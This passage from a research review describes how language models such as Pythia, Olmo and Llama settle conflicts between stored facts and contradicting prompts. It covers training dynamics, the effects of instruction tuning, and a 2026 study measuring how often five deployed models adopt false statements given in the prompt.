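Pythia-6.9B learned to take answers from the prompt before it could reliably recall capitals from memory. When the prompt contradicted the stored answer, the model at first favored the prompt's answer, then shifted toward the stored one. It remained good at answering questions about invented countries from the prompt. The shift was stronger in larger Pythia models, and Olmo-7B developed similarly.

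These checks support the order of events but don't show what caused it, because nobody varied the repetition, errors or frequencies in the text used to train Pythia or Olmo. The final preference also depends on the test. Pythia-6.9B gave the stored capital 86.8% of the time here, whereas the larger Pythia-12B favoured the false capital in 51% of Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts.

### How instruction tuning changes the balance

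Instruction tuning can make a model rely on the prompt more at first and then less. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on three common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested them on prompts that contradicted stored knowledge. When they tuned Llama on the TULU dataset, its use of the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving.

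Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations using Llama and another dataset, Alpaca:

- **New facts:** The model might have memorised facts that contradict the test prompts. But its use of false capitals still fell after they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals.
- **Too few examples with context:** Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a context. Training on those alone did not prevent the fall.
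- **Contexts the model doesn't need:** A model can say which country Lionel Messi plays for without reading the accompanying summary of his career. When they removed the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context, reliance on the context barely fell.

The removal experiment is good evidence that contexts which repeat stored knowledge cause the decline. To explain why it comes late, Goyal and colleagues point to the strength of the training signal. If p is the probability a model gives the right answer, the training signal on that answer's logit has size 1 − p. Here are some invented values:

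| | Answer requires the context | Model also knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | p = 0.10, signal 0.90 | p = 0.70, signal 0.30 |
| Later | p = 0.95, signal 0.05 | p = 0.80, signal 0.20 |

At first, most of the training signal comes from examples that require the context, so the model learns to read it. Once the model answers those well, most of the remaining signal comes from examples it can also answer from memory, and relying more on memory improves its predictions on them. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs over two training steps in a simplified one-layer transformer. Like the toy model behind JuICE, this transformer leaves out much of a real network, so the experiments on Llama are stronger evidence than the proof.

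The attempted remedies helped only partly. Adding passages with false answers to the Alpaca training data made Llama follow false biographies more often, but not instructions to give a famous quotation the wrong ending. It also cut accuracy on SQuAD, a test of ordinary reading comprehension, from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that determine which tokens attention heads attend to improved results on one set of conflicts but not on two others.

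Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Instruction tuning on the same TULU dataset raised the share of context answers from 5.3% to 77.7% in Pythia-6.9B and from 38.9% to 71.6% in Olmo-7B. But they compared the models only before and after tuning, so they could have missed a peak in between. The two teams also used different tests. Together with the mixed effects of post-training in Qwen3 and Ministral-3, these results suggest that the content of the tuning data matters more than whether a model was instruction-tuned.

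Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with a context relied more on the prompt and less on stored knowledge. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using information supplied by the user. Examples that depend on such information were rare in the three datasets they examined. When they marked these examples with a special token during tuning, models used the context better when the prompt included the token.

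### Three predictions about deployed models

If frequent facts are harder to override, the effect should also appear in deployed models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, predicts that it will, but mainly when the model has already stated its own answer. The paper divides conflicts into three situations and predicts what will matter most in each:

- When the model sees only a contradicting document, the quality of the document matters most.
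- When the model's own answer and the document are both in play, how well the model knows the fact matters most.
- When the instructions say which source to use, the instructions matter most.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each subject was. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer from the prompt. For the middle two columns, the model answered the question before seeing the false statement. The last column uses a set of 100 questions.

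| Model | Statement alone, well-known subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

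Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time, and the rate of false answers differed between the two instructions by 29 to 94 percentage points.

Popularity has a clear effect in four of the models, but the cause is less certain. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they abandoned were probably guesses. If models guess more often about obscure subjects, some of the difference between the middle columns reflects missing knowledge rather than weakly stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the main analysis doesn't control for whether the first answer was correct. The middle columns also used a prompt saying that a new source disagreed, so the models may have resisted more than when they saw the statement alone partly because of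 that wording, and not only because of their earlier answer.

The prediction about document quality rests on a comparison of earlier studies, since every document in these experiments was a single assertive sentence.

Popularity may not be the best predictor of whether a model keeps a stored fact when the prompt contradicts it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which facts that change over time were harder to override than facts that never change. Whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned stable facts about creative works. Augenstein also reports that artificial conflicts exaggerate how often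 models resist retrieved documents in practice.

A counterfactual premise belongs with the third situation, because the user has asked the model to accept it. But the instructions in this test were to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge, whereas the Eiffel Tower question requires both.
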